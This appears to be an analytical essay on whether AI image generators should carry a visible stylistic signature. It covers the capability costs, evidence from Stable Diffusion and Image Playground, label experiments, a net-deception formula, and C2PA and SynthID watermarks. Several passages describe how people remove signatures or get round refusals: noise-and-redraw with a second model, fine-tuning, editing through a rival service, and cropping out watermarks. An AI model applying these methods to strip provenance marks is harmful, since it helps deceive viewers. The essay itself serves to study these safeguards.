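Anyone who tried to remove a signature by training on the generator's own pictures might reinforce it, because AI-generated pictures can bias a model trained on them. They would need real photographs, but those are easy to find.

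### Passing the picture through a second model

People can also remove a style from a finished picture without touching the generator that made it. A common method adds noise to the picture and then uses a different diffusion model to remove that noise. The noisy version is:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of each is in the mixture. Shen and colleagues explain that diffusion models form the broad structure of a picture early, when it is mostly noise, and refine texture and colour later. If the added noise is moderate, the layout survives and the second model redraws the texture and colour in its own style.

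A second model can fairly easily remove a signature of glossy skin or an odd colour cast. A cartoon is harder to turn into a convincing photograph because its shapes are also unrealistic. If a cartoon man has enormous eyes, the model has to change his face as well as his skin, and he may no longer look like the person the cartoon showed. This is a problem for anyone trying to fake a picture of a particular politician.

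Some newer editing tools let people upload a picture and describe the change they want. If the tool is a hosted service, its owner can refuse the request, but the company whose generator made the original picture cannot block the edit. The Brennan Center's testers relied on this when they had Gemini alter a picture from Runway.

Repainting also has legitimate uses. RealGen cites earlier research that used detectors to find flawed areas in generated pictures so that software could repaint them. A photographer retouching a picture might accidentally remove a signature.

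Even simple edits can weaken a signature. Converting a picture to black and white removes anything that depends on colour, and heavy compression blurs fine texture. Cropping does less damage. A signature is more likely to survive if it appears in shape, colour and texture at once, but that also makes it more intrusive.

### Could the weights resist retraining?

A developer could try to make an open-weight model hard to fine-tune. During training, it would simulate someone teaching the model to make photographs, then adjust the weights so that the attempt worked badly. In its simplest form, the developer would minimise:

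L_keep(θ) − λ L_photo(θ′), where θ′ = θ − η∇L_photo(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, θ′ is the weights after one simulated step of fine-tuning, and η sets the size of that step. L_keep is the model's error on drawings, which the developer wants to keep low. L_photo is its error on photographs, which should stay high even after the simulated step. The number λ sets how much resistance to fine-tuning matters relative to drawing quality.

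A developer who tries to make a model resist fine-tuning has to guess how people will fine-tune it, since they can train for more steps, use different photographs or choose another kind of adapter. Photographs also cover every subject and have much in common with realistic drawings, so blocking them all without damaging the drawings would be hard. Hawkins and colleagues think that open-model developers can't completely prevent deepfakes because fine-tuning is so effective. No such defence seems to have been tested against fine-tuning for photographic realism. FLUX.1-dev's quick improvement isn't evidence that these defences fail, because the researchers weren't working against one.

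Resistance could still be useful if it made fine-tuning expensive. If it raised the compute needed from 5 GPU-hours to 5,000, fine-tuning would cost about $15,000 at $3 an hour, and most hobbyists wouldn't pay that. But only one person has to, because everyone else can download the result. The celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each, which would put the cost at roughly $35 per download.

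## What does the limit cost in capability?

A generator that refused to make anything photographic would turn down roughly two in five of users' requests. A recognisable house style seems to reduce capability much less. In blind votes, people like the familiar "AI look" about as much as the output of a similar model that Krea trained to avoid it. Limits can also spoil pictures that nobody meant to restrict, and they can drive users away. These effects are harder to measure because the limited models often had other faults.

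### Who needs a photographic look

Many people, sometimes including satirists, want a realistic picture without wanting to deceive anyone. A furniture shop may want to show a sofa in a sunlit living room without hiring the room. A film director may want to preview how a street would look at night through a long lens, and a history teacher may want to show a Roman kitchen in use.

A drawing would suit some users almost as well as a photorealistic image. Medical illustrators often prefer drawings, which can leave out the blood and fat that hide an organ. But a student nurse learning to recognise a rash needs to see what it looks like on skin.

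Arena, a website where the public votes on the output of AI models, sorted more than four million prompts for image generators into seven overlapping categories. The largest, "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery", contained about 43% of prompts. One example is a request for a misty Danish village as if photographed with a Nikon camera and a 50mm lens. Another category, for branding and commercial design, includes product photography.

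The 43% figure may not hold for ordinary users, because some people use Arena to test models, and a detailed photographic scene is a good test. The category also includes film and television looks, and a stylised picture could provide some of these.

Adobe's *“Halftone” “nostalgia” and more* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't include a percentage. It reviewed millions of prompts that people in more than 20 countries gave Adobe's Firefly generator in 2025. The two most common style terms were "photo" and "cinematic". "Hyperrealism" became less popular over the year, while "grainy" and "halftone" became more so. Adobe took this as a sign that audiences want a human touch. It may also mean that people want photographs to look less polished, since real photographs can be grainy.

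### What a house style costs in votes

Public rankings give a rough price for a visible style. Voters see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the one that better reflects the prompt. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is Δ points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst has a rating of 1195 and Midjourney's version 7 has 878. Under the Elo formula, with a gap of 317 points, the OpenAI model would be expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−317/400)), or about 86%, of head-to-head comparisons. A gap of 100 points would give 64%, and equal ratings would give 50%.

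Only the gaps between models' ratings matter, because the Artificial Analysis scale has shifted. An earlier version of its table rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 and the current one rates it at 1171, though the model hasn't become worse.

Midjourney's 317-point deficit doesn't measure the effect of its style, because OpenAI's model is 17 months newer and differs in almost every other way. A better comparison needs two models that differ mainly in their look, and the closest pair is FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 Krea [dev]. In RealGen's test, the Krea version beat real photographs about three times as often as the ordinary version did. But Artificial Analysis rates the Krea version at 844 and the ordinary one at 841, which means the more realistic model would win 50.4% of votes. Given the margins of error, the true figure is probably between 49% and 52%.

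Removing the AI look therefore made the pictures seem much more real without making them noticeably more popular. This is not very surprising, because the look came partly from training on what people like. The votes also cover every kind of prompt, including requests for drawings, where realistic skin is no advantage. Krea also started from a different base model, which could have had weaknesses that hid a benefit from removing the look.

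A deliberate signature might cost more than this, because its maker would choose it to be noticed, not to be liked.

Comparing DALL·E 3 with its successor, GPT Image 1, gives a second estimate. Arena's category tables name only the companies, but the order and vote counts make it fairly clear which of OpenAI's entries are these two models. In the photographic category on 9 April 2026, Arena rated them 940 and 1115, so DALL·E 3 would win about 27% of votes between the two. In the cartoon category on 25 May, Arena rated them 988 and 1115, which gives DALL·E 3 about 32%.

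DALL·E 3 did five or six percentage points worse against its successor when people wanted photographs. Its glossy style may be the reason, or OpenAI may have improved photographs more than cartoons. The model's age explains much more of its low ranking. On 29 November 2026, Arena ranked DALL·E 3 82nd of 88 models for art, where a photographic look matters much less.

A model with a recognisable style can still rank first. LLM Stats' *Best AI for Image Generation in 2026* (2026) ranked GPT Image 2 first among ten models on blind votes, but listed its "distinctive house style" as a drawback because people can recognise its pictures.

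### Stable Diffusion's missing bodies

The best-known case of unintended damage is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after filtering adult images out of its training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to prevent either images of children or pornographic ones (Fortune, 2022). He said no critic had explained why a model should include both, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*.

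Users soon complained that the new model was bad at drawing people, clothed or not. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* explains that the aggressive filter left fewer people of any kind in the training data. A moderator of an online group for adult AI images, quoted by The Decoder, objected to such limits in general, saying nothing stops an artist's brush from drawing whatever the artist likes.

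Stability AI responded within weeks. It loosened the filter so that it removed fewer harmless images, then trained version 2.0 further on the newly filtered data, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company said anatomy and hands improved.

This is fairly good evidence that the filter was at fault, because the company could inspect its own data and the model improved after the company changed the filter. But version 2.1 also had more training, which might have helped by itself. Version 2.0 had also introduced other changes. According to Fortune, Mostaque said that a different way of encoding data had made celebrities and artists' styles harder to produce, and Weights & Biases mentions a wider focus on non-human subjects. The filter probably caused much of the damage, but nobody seems to have published a test that changed only the filter.

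The explanation is weaker for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024. In *Girl lying on the grass*, DIOcheng complained that the model, unlike the older SDXL, couldn't produce a normal picture of that scene. Another user in the thread found the new model excellent at objects. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some users blamed censorship, and *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024) drew the parallel with version 2.0.

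The pattern fits a nudity filter. Pornography presumably contains more people lying down than most photographs do, so removing it would leave a model with fewer examples of that pose. But Techzine called this explanation speculative, and Stability AI did not confirm it. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* reports the company's admission that the launch fell short. It lists certain poses and words that were rare in the training data among the model's weaknesses, but does not explain why they were rare.

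Size is another possible cause. The Medium model has 2 billion parameters, and the largest in the family has 8 billion. Artificial Analysis rates Stable Diffusion 3 Large 118 points above Medium, which means Large would win about 66% of votes between the two. If Stability AI trained both on the same filtered images, the filter can't explain that gap.

Average ratings hardly show this kind of damage. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has trouble with people on grass, yet it rates 43 points above SDXL, enough to win 56% of votes. A limit can ruin one kind of picture while the model as a whole improves. For the same reason, the tie between the two FLUX models doesn't prove that a house style is harmless to everyone. A shop that needs convincing fabric could find the pictures much less useful while the average barely changed.

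Filtering photographs out of the training data would be far more drastic than filtering out pornography. Photographs show how real bodies bend, which helps even a model that makes only drawings, so removing them could weaken the model. Checking finished pictures avoids this risk because it leaves the model unchanged.

Similar complaints about DALL·E 3 are only anecdotal. In the forum post *Photorealism issue realism with dalle-3*, a user wrote that faces, including those of cats, often looked like poor computer renders, although orcs came out quite well. The user said this hadn't happened at first and asked whether it was now a policy restriction. One person's impression can't settle that, but a general weakness in the model seems at least as likely, since a rule about real people shouldn't affect cats.

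### How people received Image Playground

Some photographers liked Apple's drawn styles. When Image Playground came out, PetaPixel's *Apple’s Text-to-Image AI ‘Image Playground’ Targets Fun, not Photorealism* called Apple's general approach to AI "a welcome change of pace for photographers". The writer thought the app was goofy but didn't mind, because it wasn't meant to replace photography.

Most later assessments were harsher. eWeek's *Apple's Image Playground Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade Yet* (2026) said that people had largely dismissed the app for its cartoon-style output, which looked increasingly dated as photorealism became common in rival products. Lomener (2026), in *Enfrentamos al nuevo Image Playground de iOS 27 contra ChatGPT y Gemini*, called it the app that almost nobody opened. That is a reviewer's impression, and Apple doesn't seem to have published usage figures.

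Reviewers criticized the quality of Image Playground's pictures as well as their style. Cattafesta (2026), in *Aperçu d'Image Playground sur iOS 27*, credited the old version for running on the user's own device but complained about the poor quality of its pictures. Cult of Mac found extra fingers and limbs, including a dragon with five limbs and a party-going potato chip with three legs, as well as incorrect laces on an American football. None of these pictures needed to look like a photograph. A company that offered only drawings might have had a much better reception if it had drawn them well.

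Opinion improved gradually after the 2026 change. Cattafesta's headline in June called the test version more ambitious but still unconvincing. One of the two Cult of Mac reviewers was fairly enthusiastic, while the other thought it was about two years behind its rivals, citing generated images with gibberish in a newspaper headline and nearly identical computers at a desert party. By 25 November, AppleInsider's *Image Playground is finally decent, and it's about time* (2026) described the app as worth using, and credited better image generation and the ability to edit photographs by describing the desired change.

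Apple replaced the model, added editing and lifted the limit on style in a single update, so no one can tell from its experience how many users the limit alone drove away. To find out, Apple would have had to give some users the new model restricted to drawn styles.

### Rivals copy the phone camera

While Apple offered drawings, other companies were making their pictures look less artificial. Johnson's *AI image generators are getting better by getting worse* describes how the smooth, glowing look of earlier generators gave way to clutter and imperfect light. Google's Nano Banana Pro often reproduced the look of phone photos, including brightened shadows and heavy sharpening. Ben Sandofsky, a co-founder of the camera app Halide, told Johnson that Google might have "sidestepped around the uncanny valley" this way, avoiding the unease people feel at something almost lifelike.

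Other companies let users adjust the look of their images. Adobe's Firefly has a "Visual Intensity" control that tones down the AI look, and Meta's generator has a "Stylization" slider. These controls make sense if the look is a matter of taste, but a company that relied on it to prevent deception would be giving users an easy way to remove that safeguard.

Companies work hard on realism even though voters hardly rewarded it in Krea's case. One reason may be that the rankings test pictures made from text alone. Johnson says the first Nano Banana became popular when people used it to turn themselves into realistic figurines, and a colleague of hers noticed that it preserved his face better than other tools did. People care a lot about whether a picture of them looks like them, and a ranking based on pictures of Danish villages and imaginary dragons doesn't measure that.

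### When a look sells

Midjourney's early success is the best argument that limiting photorealism needn't drive users away. By the summer of 2022, it had attracted about a million members with a painterly default style. WIRED's *Why Does AI Art Look Like a 70s Prog Rock Album Cover* (2023) recalls that Jason Allen won an art contest with a Midjourney picture, despite its recognisable look. A newspaper reader congratulated him on getting an algorithm to produce something like a 1970s album cover.

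Midjourney may have grown more because it was available than because of its look. DALL·E 2 was still invitation-only for part of that summer, so many people who wanted to try an image generator had few alternatives.

Midjourney stayed popular with voters after it stopped limiting realism. Version 6, which still had its own style, led Artificial Analysis's ranking when it launched, winning 71% of its matches, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. But by late 2026, Midjourney had fallen far behind the leaders.

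Some people still prefer pictures from older models. The essay *Coarse is Better* compares Midjourney version 2 with Nano Banana Pro on prompts such as electron contours in the style of Italian futurism, and calls newer models much better at making images but "infinitely worse at making art". That is a good reason for a company that serves artists to keep a strong style, but it wouldn't persuade the furniture shop.

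### A default, a ceiling and a cap for real people

The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much a general ceiling would lower a generator's rating. Suppose a generator that makes only drawings loses every vote when the prompt asks for a photographic look but is as good as its rival on all other requests. At Arena's 43% share of such prompts, it would win half of the remaining 57%, or 28.5% of all votes, which corresponds to a deficit of about 160 points. In the table from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI gained 161 points between GPT Image 1 in April 2025 and GPT Image 2 in April 2026, so the ceiling would cancel out about a year of progress.

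The real deficit would probably be smaller, since some voters would choose an attractive drawing over a dull photograph. But for someone who needs a photograph, the loss is greater than a vote would show, because even a good drawing may be useless to them.

Capping realism only in pictures of real people would affect far fewer requests. Nobody seems to have published how many prompts ask for a realistic picture of an identifiable person. If one in 20 photographic prompts did, the cap would affect about 2% of all requests, and the generator would lose around 7 points by the same calculation. Wrongly capping other requests would add only a little to that loss, since OpenAI's checks for GPT-4o rarely refused ordinary requests.

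How much a limit on photorealism reduces a product's usefulness depends heavily on what the product is for. Most people who edit photographs on a phone edit pictures of themselves, their friends and their families. Limiting photorealism for all real people would make the tool much less useful to them, while limiting it only for public figures would hardly matter.

A default style doesn't prevent users from requesting another, so it mainly inconveniences people who don't say what they want. According to Adobe, the average Firefly prompt was 23 characters long in January 2025, about the length of "a dog running on a road". By December it had grown to 47 characters, partly because Adobe suggested wording. Someone who types the shorter prompt hoping for a snapshot would get a painting and have to ask again. That is a minor nuisance for the user, but a company competing for casual customers may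 not want their first picture to be the wrong kind.

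## What happens when only some generators are limited?

If only some generators limit realism, people who want a convincing fake can use one of the others. Those fakes may also become slightly more believable, because viewers who know what the limited generators' pictures look like may assume anything else is a photograph. In experiments where only some items carried labels or warnings, belief in the unmarked items usually rose by one or two percentage points. The number of people who switch generators could matter far more, but nobody seems to have measured it.

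### A refusal and a rival

When Apple chose drawn styles in 2024, it knew that many other tools made photorealistic images, as John Giannandrea acknowledged in remarks quoted by The Decoder. That August, the Canadian start-up Ideogram released version 2.0 of its generator and advertised that it could "create images that can convincingly pass as real photos". PetaPixel's *Ideogram 2.0 Dangerously Lets You Generate Photorealistic AI Images of Anything* reports that its writer signed up and within seconds had photorealistic pictures of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump holding hands, and of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Midjourney refused the same prompts.

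Midjourney's refusal would have delayed a forger only as long as it takes to open an account with Ideogram. It kept Midjourney's name off the picture, which benefits the company, but if everyone it refused had done what PetaPixel's writer did, the number of fakes would have stayed the same. Companies don't seem to publish anything about what users do after a refusal, and they probably can't see most of it.

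People can also take real photographs instead. Trump had shared very similar T-shirt pictures that week, and two of them were real photographs of a supporter who likes Taylor Swift, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The essay points out that a campaign could have got more of these by giving away T-shirts at a rally.

### Which tools made the fakes in circulation?

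Fact-checkers can often tell that a picture is generated, but they rarely know which generator made it. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) collected 3,876 fact-checked claims from January to May 2026. About 32% involved AI, and 422 were AI-generated images. The report records the technique, such as full generation or a face swap, but not which generator was used. Its figures are rough because an AI model sorted the claims and the searches favoured English.

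Larger collections have the same gap. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) gathered over 150,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes, the corrections X users write for each other, and classified the images and videos as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated. The photorealistic images in *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024) had no discernible watermarks, which made them hard to trace.

When fact-checkers do trace a picture to a generator, it is often one of Google's. The man who made a viral fake picture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro's capture told the news agency AFP that he had used Google's Nano Banana Pro and cropped out a watermark, according to Particle's *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture*. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, to show that a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-generated. The Next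 Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the watermark had survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

Google marks its pictures and offers a tool that reads the mark, so its pictures are easier to trace. These cases therefore don't show that Google's generators make most of the fakes, and a ranking of generators by traced fakes would mostly reflect how well their makers mark pictures. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) warns that a missing watermark can just mean that someone made the picture with a different tool. At the time, checking for OpenAI's marks required a separate OpenAI detector.

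The Maduro case suggests that convenience matters even to people whose fakes go viral. The man could have used a free open-weight model, which would have left no watermark to crop, but he used a popular product from one of the biggest technology companies. If that product had given every picture an obvious style, he might have looked for another product or not bothered.

### Fakes that need no generator

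Anyone who can't get a photorealistic image from a generator can still put a false caption on a real photograph. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of 135,838 fact checks going back to 1995, found that this sort of misuse was the most common form of image manipulation, and that the picture was often unaltered. In ImageWhisperer's 2026 data, old or out-of-context pictures and videos still made up 29% of claims, compared with 11% for AI-generated images.

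Studies of the 2024 elections suggest that convincing AI fakes were fairly rare. In the Knight essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

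Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* sorted 70 political deepfakes from the same US election by their realism and their attitude to the person shown. It found that 78.3% were unrealistic and 11.6% were both realistic and negative. The newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to have produced the realistic negative ones. A wider count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, cited in CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, found 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation in 50 countries.

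All these figures predate the generators that fooled about half of viewers in late 2025. They also include only fakes that somebody noticed, and the most realistic ones are the most likely to go unnoticed. In December 2024, the researcher Zeve Sanderson told Michigan Public that there was still no "really good, rigorous sense" of who had used generative AI at scale, or why.

### Casual and determined users

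A limit on one popular generator should affect casual users much more than determined ones. A political campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars to get around the limit, but that expense would stop almost anyone who wants to make a joke on a phone.

The best evidence that small obstacles matter comes from Grok, which removed one by letting people on X edit photographs with a simple request. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok then generated millions of sexualised images. People had been able to make such images on their own computers for years, using adapters. It's hard to believe that they would have made millions of these pictures anyway, although nobody knows how many of the users had already tried other tools. The harm was mostly humiliation rather than deception, but convenience probably affects both similarly.

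A small group of heavy users could cancel out much of the benefit of limiting only some generators. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that about 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US election were AI-generated, and that 10% of the people sharing images accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. If those people made their own images and switched to an unlimited generator, most of the AI-generated images would then come from that generator. But they may have only shared images other people made, and many of those images weren't meant to fool anyone.

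*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because this lowers their legal and reputational risk. They would have little reason to avoid a generator with a stylistic signature, so the signature might appear on most political AI images but be absent from most of the deceptive ones. A company that counted only how many images kept its signature would greatly overestimate how well the measure prevents deception.

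### Belief in pictures without a mark

Research on the implied authenticity effect began with written news. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032, but headlines without a warning were rated 0.011 higher than in a group that saw no warnings. This increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

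In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, three-quarters of the false headlines had the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture as a warning. Participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps. With stamps, this fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines and rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones. The instructions had explained that a headline without a stamp might be unchecked, so a clear explanation doesn't seem to prevent the increase for unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps to most of the true headlines slightly reversed it.

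AI labels can have a similar effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Labels lowered the ratings of the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031).

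That gain was desirable for real photographs, which gained 0.024 when the researchers analysed the two kinds of image separately. The gain for unlabelled AI images was 0.011, which wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the two gains differ.

Other results are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling some pictures made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images because two effects cancelled out. Seeing labels made people think an unlabelled image was more likely to be human-made, but also made them more sceptical in general.

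Labelling every AI image can still make some false claims more believable. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people judged 24 posts, and those who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. For false claims with AI images, labels only modestly raised the share that participants correctly rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

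Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a visual style. A style might raise belief in other pictures less than a label does, since it gives viewers no reason to think anyone has checked the rest of the feed. But it might also teach people to expect all AI pictures to look that way. Someone who learned in 2022 that Midjourney's pictures resembled paintings may have been less suspicious of its photorealistic picture of the Pope in 2023.

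How much a mark lowers trust in a picture may also depend on whether the picture appears among unmarked ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written either by a person or by AI. Calling them AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of both. Social media feeds contain such a mix, so a mark should lower trust there.

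### Real photographs dismissed as fakes

The opposite danger is that people stop believing real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. People who thought so were less interested in the outlet's newsletter and thought less of its quality, by about 10 percentage points in each case. Labels on the AI images did little to correct such mistakes. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so part of the difference may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

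Labels can make people doubt true claims as well. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, participants were less likely to believe a true claim if its AI illustration carried a label. They also leaned towards answering "false" whether or not they saw labels. One of the project's focus groups worried that a wrong label on a historic photograph could make people question the Holocaust or the September 11 attacks.

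Politicians can claim that a genuine but embarrassing picture is AI-generated, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. If every generator left a signature in its pictures, they would have to explain why this one didn't have it. When only some generators are limited, they can say that one of the others made it. Partial adoption gives honest photographers very little protection, even if it helps people identify a fair number of fakes.

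### Both effects in one formula

A simple formula combines the benefit of a signature with the added belief in pictures that lack it:

Net deceptions prevented = N[k(b₀ − b₁) − (1 − k)g]

- N is the number of deceptive generated images, with one viewer for each.
- k is the share of them that still carry the signature when the viewer sees them.
- b₀ is the probability that the viewer believes an image without the signature.
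- b₁ is the probability that the viewer believes an image with it.
- g is the added belief in unmarked images because other images carry the signature.

k falls when people switch to another generator or remove the signature. If the limited generators would have made 40% of the deceptive images, and half of the people behind those images switch or remove the signature, k is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In an invented case, there are 1,000 deceptive images, and k = 0.2, b₀ = 0.5, b₁ = 0.1 and g = 0.02. Without any signature, 500 viewers would be deceived. The signature appears on 200 images and prevents 200 × 0.4 = 80 deceptions. The other 800 images become slightly more believable, which adds 800 × 0.02 = 16 deceptions. The net result is 64 fewer deceptions, a reduction of about 13%.

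The signature would have no net benefit if g reached k(b₀ − b₁)/(1 − k), which is 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 here. That is about nine times the gain for unlabelled AI images in the German experiment, so the margin looks comfortable.

The net benefit shrinks quickly if the signature reduces belief by less. A b₁ of 0.1 means that the signature removes four-fifths of belief, but the earlier rough estimate was that a recognisable style removes only 20% to 44% of a picture's influence. If belief fell by 20%, b₁ would be 0.4. The signature would then prevent 20 deceptions and add 16, for a net benefit of four, and the two would be equal at a g of 0.025.

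The formula also gives the smallest k at which a signature is worthwhile, which is g/(b₀ − b₁ + g). Here are the results with the effects that researchers have measured for warnings and labels:

| Experiment | Share of false or AI items marked | Fall for marked items | Rise for unmarked items | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, perceived accuracy | Half | 3.2 points | 1.1 points | 26% |
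| Pennycook and colleagues, sharing | Three-quarters | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, perceived authenticity | Half | 9 points | 1.1 points | 11% |

A signature on 20% of deceptive images would be worthwhile if it worked like the German AI labels, but harmful if it worked like the American news warnings. This comparison probably underrates the signature, because g should be smaller when fewer images carry a mark.

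Pennycook and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person updates a belief. Their model concerns fact-checking, but the reasoning carries over to a signature. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is real, and that a share s of generated pictures carry the signature. If the picture has no signature, the chance that it is real becomes:

0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)] = 1/(2 − s)

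If the viewer correctly assumes that s is 0.2, the chance rises to about 56%, so g is 0.06. If the viewer assumes that a third of generated pictures have the signature, the chance rises to 60%, and g reaches the break-even value of 0.10. A company that publicised its signature could therefore do harm if people thought that most generators used it. Real viewers seem to draw this inference much more weakly. With half the AI images labelled, the same calculation gives a g of 0.17, but Pawelczyk and colleagues measured 0.011.

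### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't count false claims that use real photographs. ImageWhisperer's data included about 2,700 out-of-context pictures and videos for every 1,000 AI-generated images. If the signature also raised each out-of-context item's probability of being believed by 0.02, it would add another 54 deceptions, reducing the net benefit in the invented case to ten fewer deceptions.

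The calculation also leaves out genuine photographs with honest captions, which outnumber all the others in most feeds. Suppose 10,000 of them appear alongside the 1,000 fakes. If the signature made people one percentage point more sceptical of everything unmarked, they would disbelieve 100 more honest photographs, which exceeds the 64 deceptions prevented. If belief in honest photographs instead rose by 0.024, as in the German experiment, people would correctly believe 240 more. The signature's effect on trust in ordinary photographs could therefore matter more than its effect on the fakes.

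The formula treats N as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of casual users giving up on making fakes. If 50 of the 1,000 would-be deceivers gave up because their usual app produced only drawings, that alone would prevent about 25 deceptions.

The evidence for the inputs is uneven. Experiments have measured g directly, but only for labels and warnings. Experiments on b₀ and b₁ have used doctored photographs and deepfake videos, but none tested a generator's style. N is known only from counts of detected fakes. There is almost no evidence for k, which depends on where deceptive images come from and what people do when a generator won't make them. Generator companies could supply some of the evidence for k by matching known fakes against their records and publishing how many came from their products and how many of those still had the signature when they spread.

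## Are labels and hidden watermarks a better answer?

Hidden watermarks and signed metadata barely affect how a picture looks, but they warn only people who use a detector or a platform that displays the result. A distinctive visible style can warn anyone who recognizes it. Watermarks are therefore more useful to fact-checkers, while a visible style is more useful to someone scrolling through a feed. Several recent legal rules also apply only to pictures that look real.

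| Measure | Can viewers see it unaided? | Does it survive copying and editing? | Cost to the picture | Who has to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic signature | Yes, if they know the look | Cropping and screenshots, usually; heavy compression can weaken it | The whole picture changes | The generator's maker |
| Text label | Yes | A label in the corner survives screenshots but not cropping; a platform's label is lost when someone downloads the picture | None, or a covered corner | The publisher or the platform |
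| Signed metadata | No | Not screenshots, and often not re-encoding | None | The maker, editing programs, platforms and someone who checks |
| Hidden watermark | No | Usually, unless someone tries to remove it | Too small to see | The maker, whoever runs the detector and someone who checks |

### How signed metadata works

Provenance metadata is a record in the image file of where the picture came from. The main standard is C2PA, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The generator's software records that AI made the picture. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture data changes, and signs the record and the hash with the company's private key. Anyone can use software to recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

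Such a record is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they compress uploads. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its watermark, notes that people often strip metadata by accident and can easily remove it on purpose.

Unlike the other measures, signed metadata can provide evidence that a photograph is real. Some cameras and phones sign pictures as they take them, so a photographer accused of faking a picture could produce the signed original. The absence of an AI watermark would not prove that the picture was real.

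### How SynthID works

SynthID adds its pattern after the generator has finished the picture. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes across the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for them. Because the encoder is separate, it works with any generator, but people who run an open-weight model at home can also leave it out.

In a simplified example, the encoder hides a pattern of 100 ones and zeros in a picture. In an unmarked photograph, the decoder reads each digit correctly only by chance, so about 50 match. If the detector requires at least 80 matches, it will wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked photograph in a billion. If compression spoils 10% of the pattern in a marked picture, about 90 digits still match, and the detector easily recognizes it. If editing spoils 30%, only about 70 match, and the detector will usually miss the picture.

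A positive result is therefore strong evidence that AI made or edited the picture, but a negative result is weak evidence that it didn't. The picture may have lost its mark or come from a generator that never added one.

By October 2026, Google had counted more than 180 billion pieces of content with a SynthID mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao had also adopted SynthID, and Apple followed that month. People can check a picture by uploading it to synthid.com. Previously, most people had to use Google's Gemini or OpenAI's website (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026).

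### What survives

Google designed SynthID to survive everyday handling, including cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). The watermark in the fake picture of Mitch McConnell in hospital survived reposting on two platforms, which suggests that the design works outside the laboratory.

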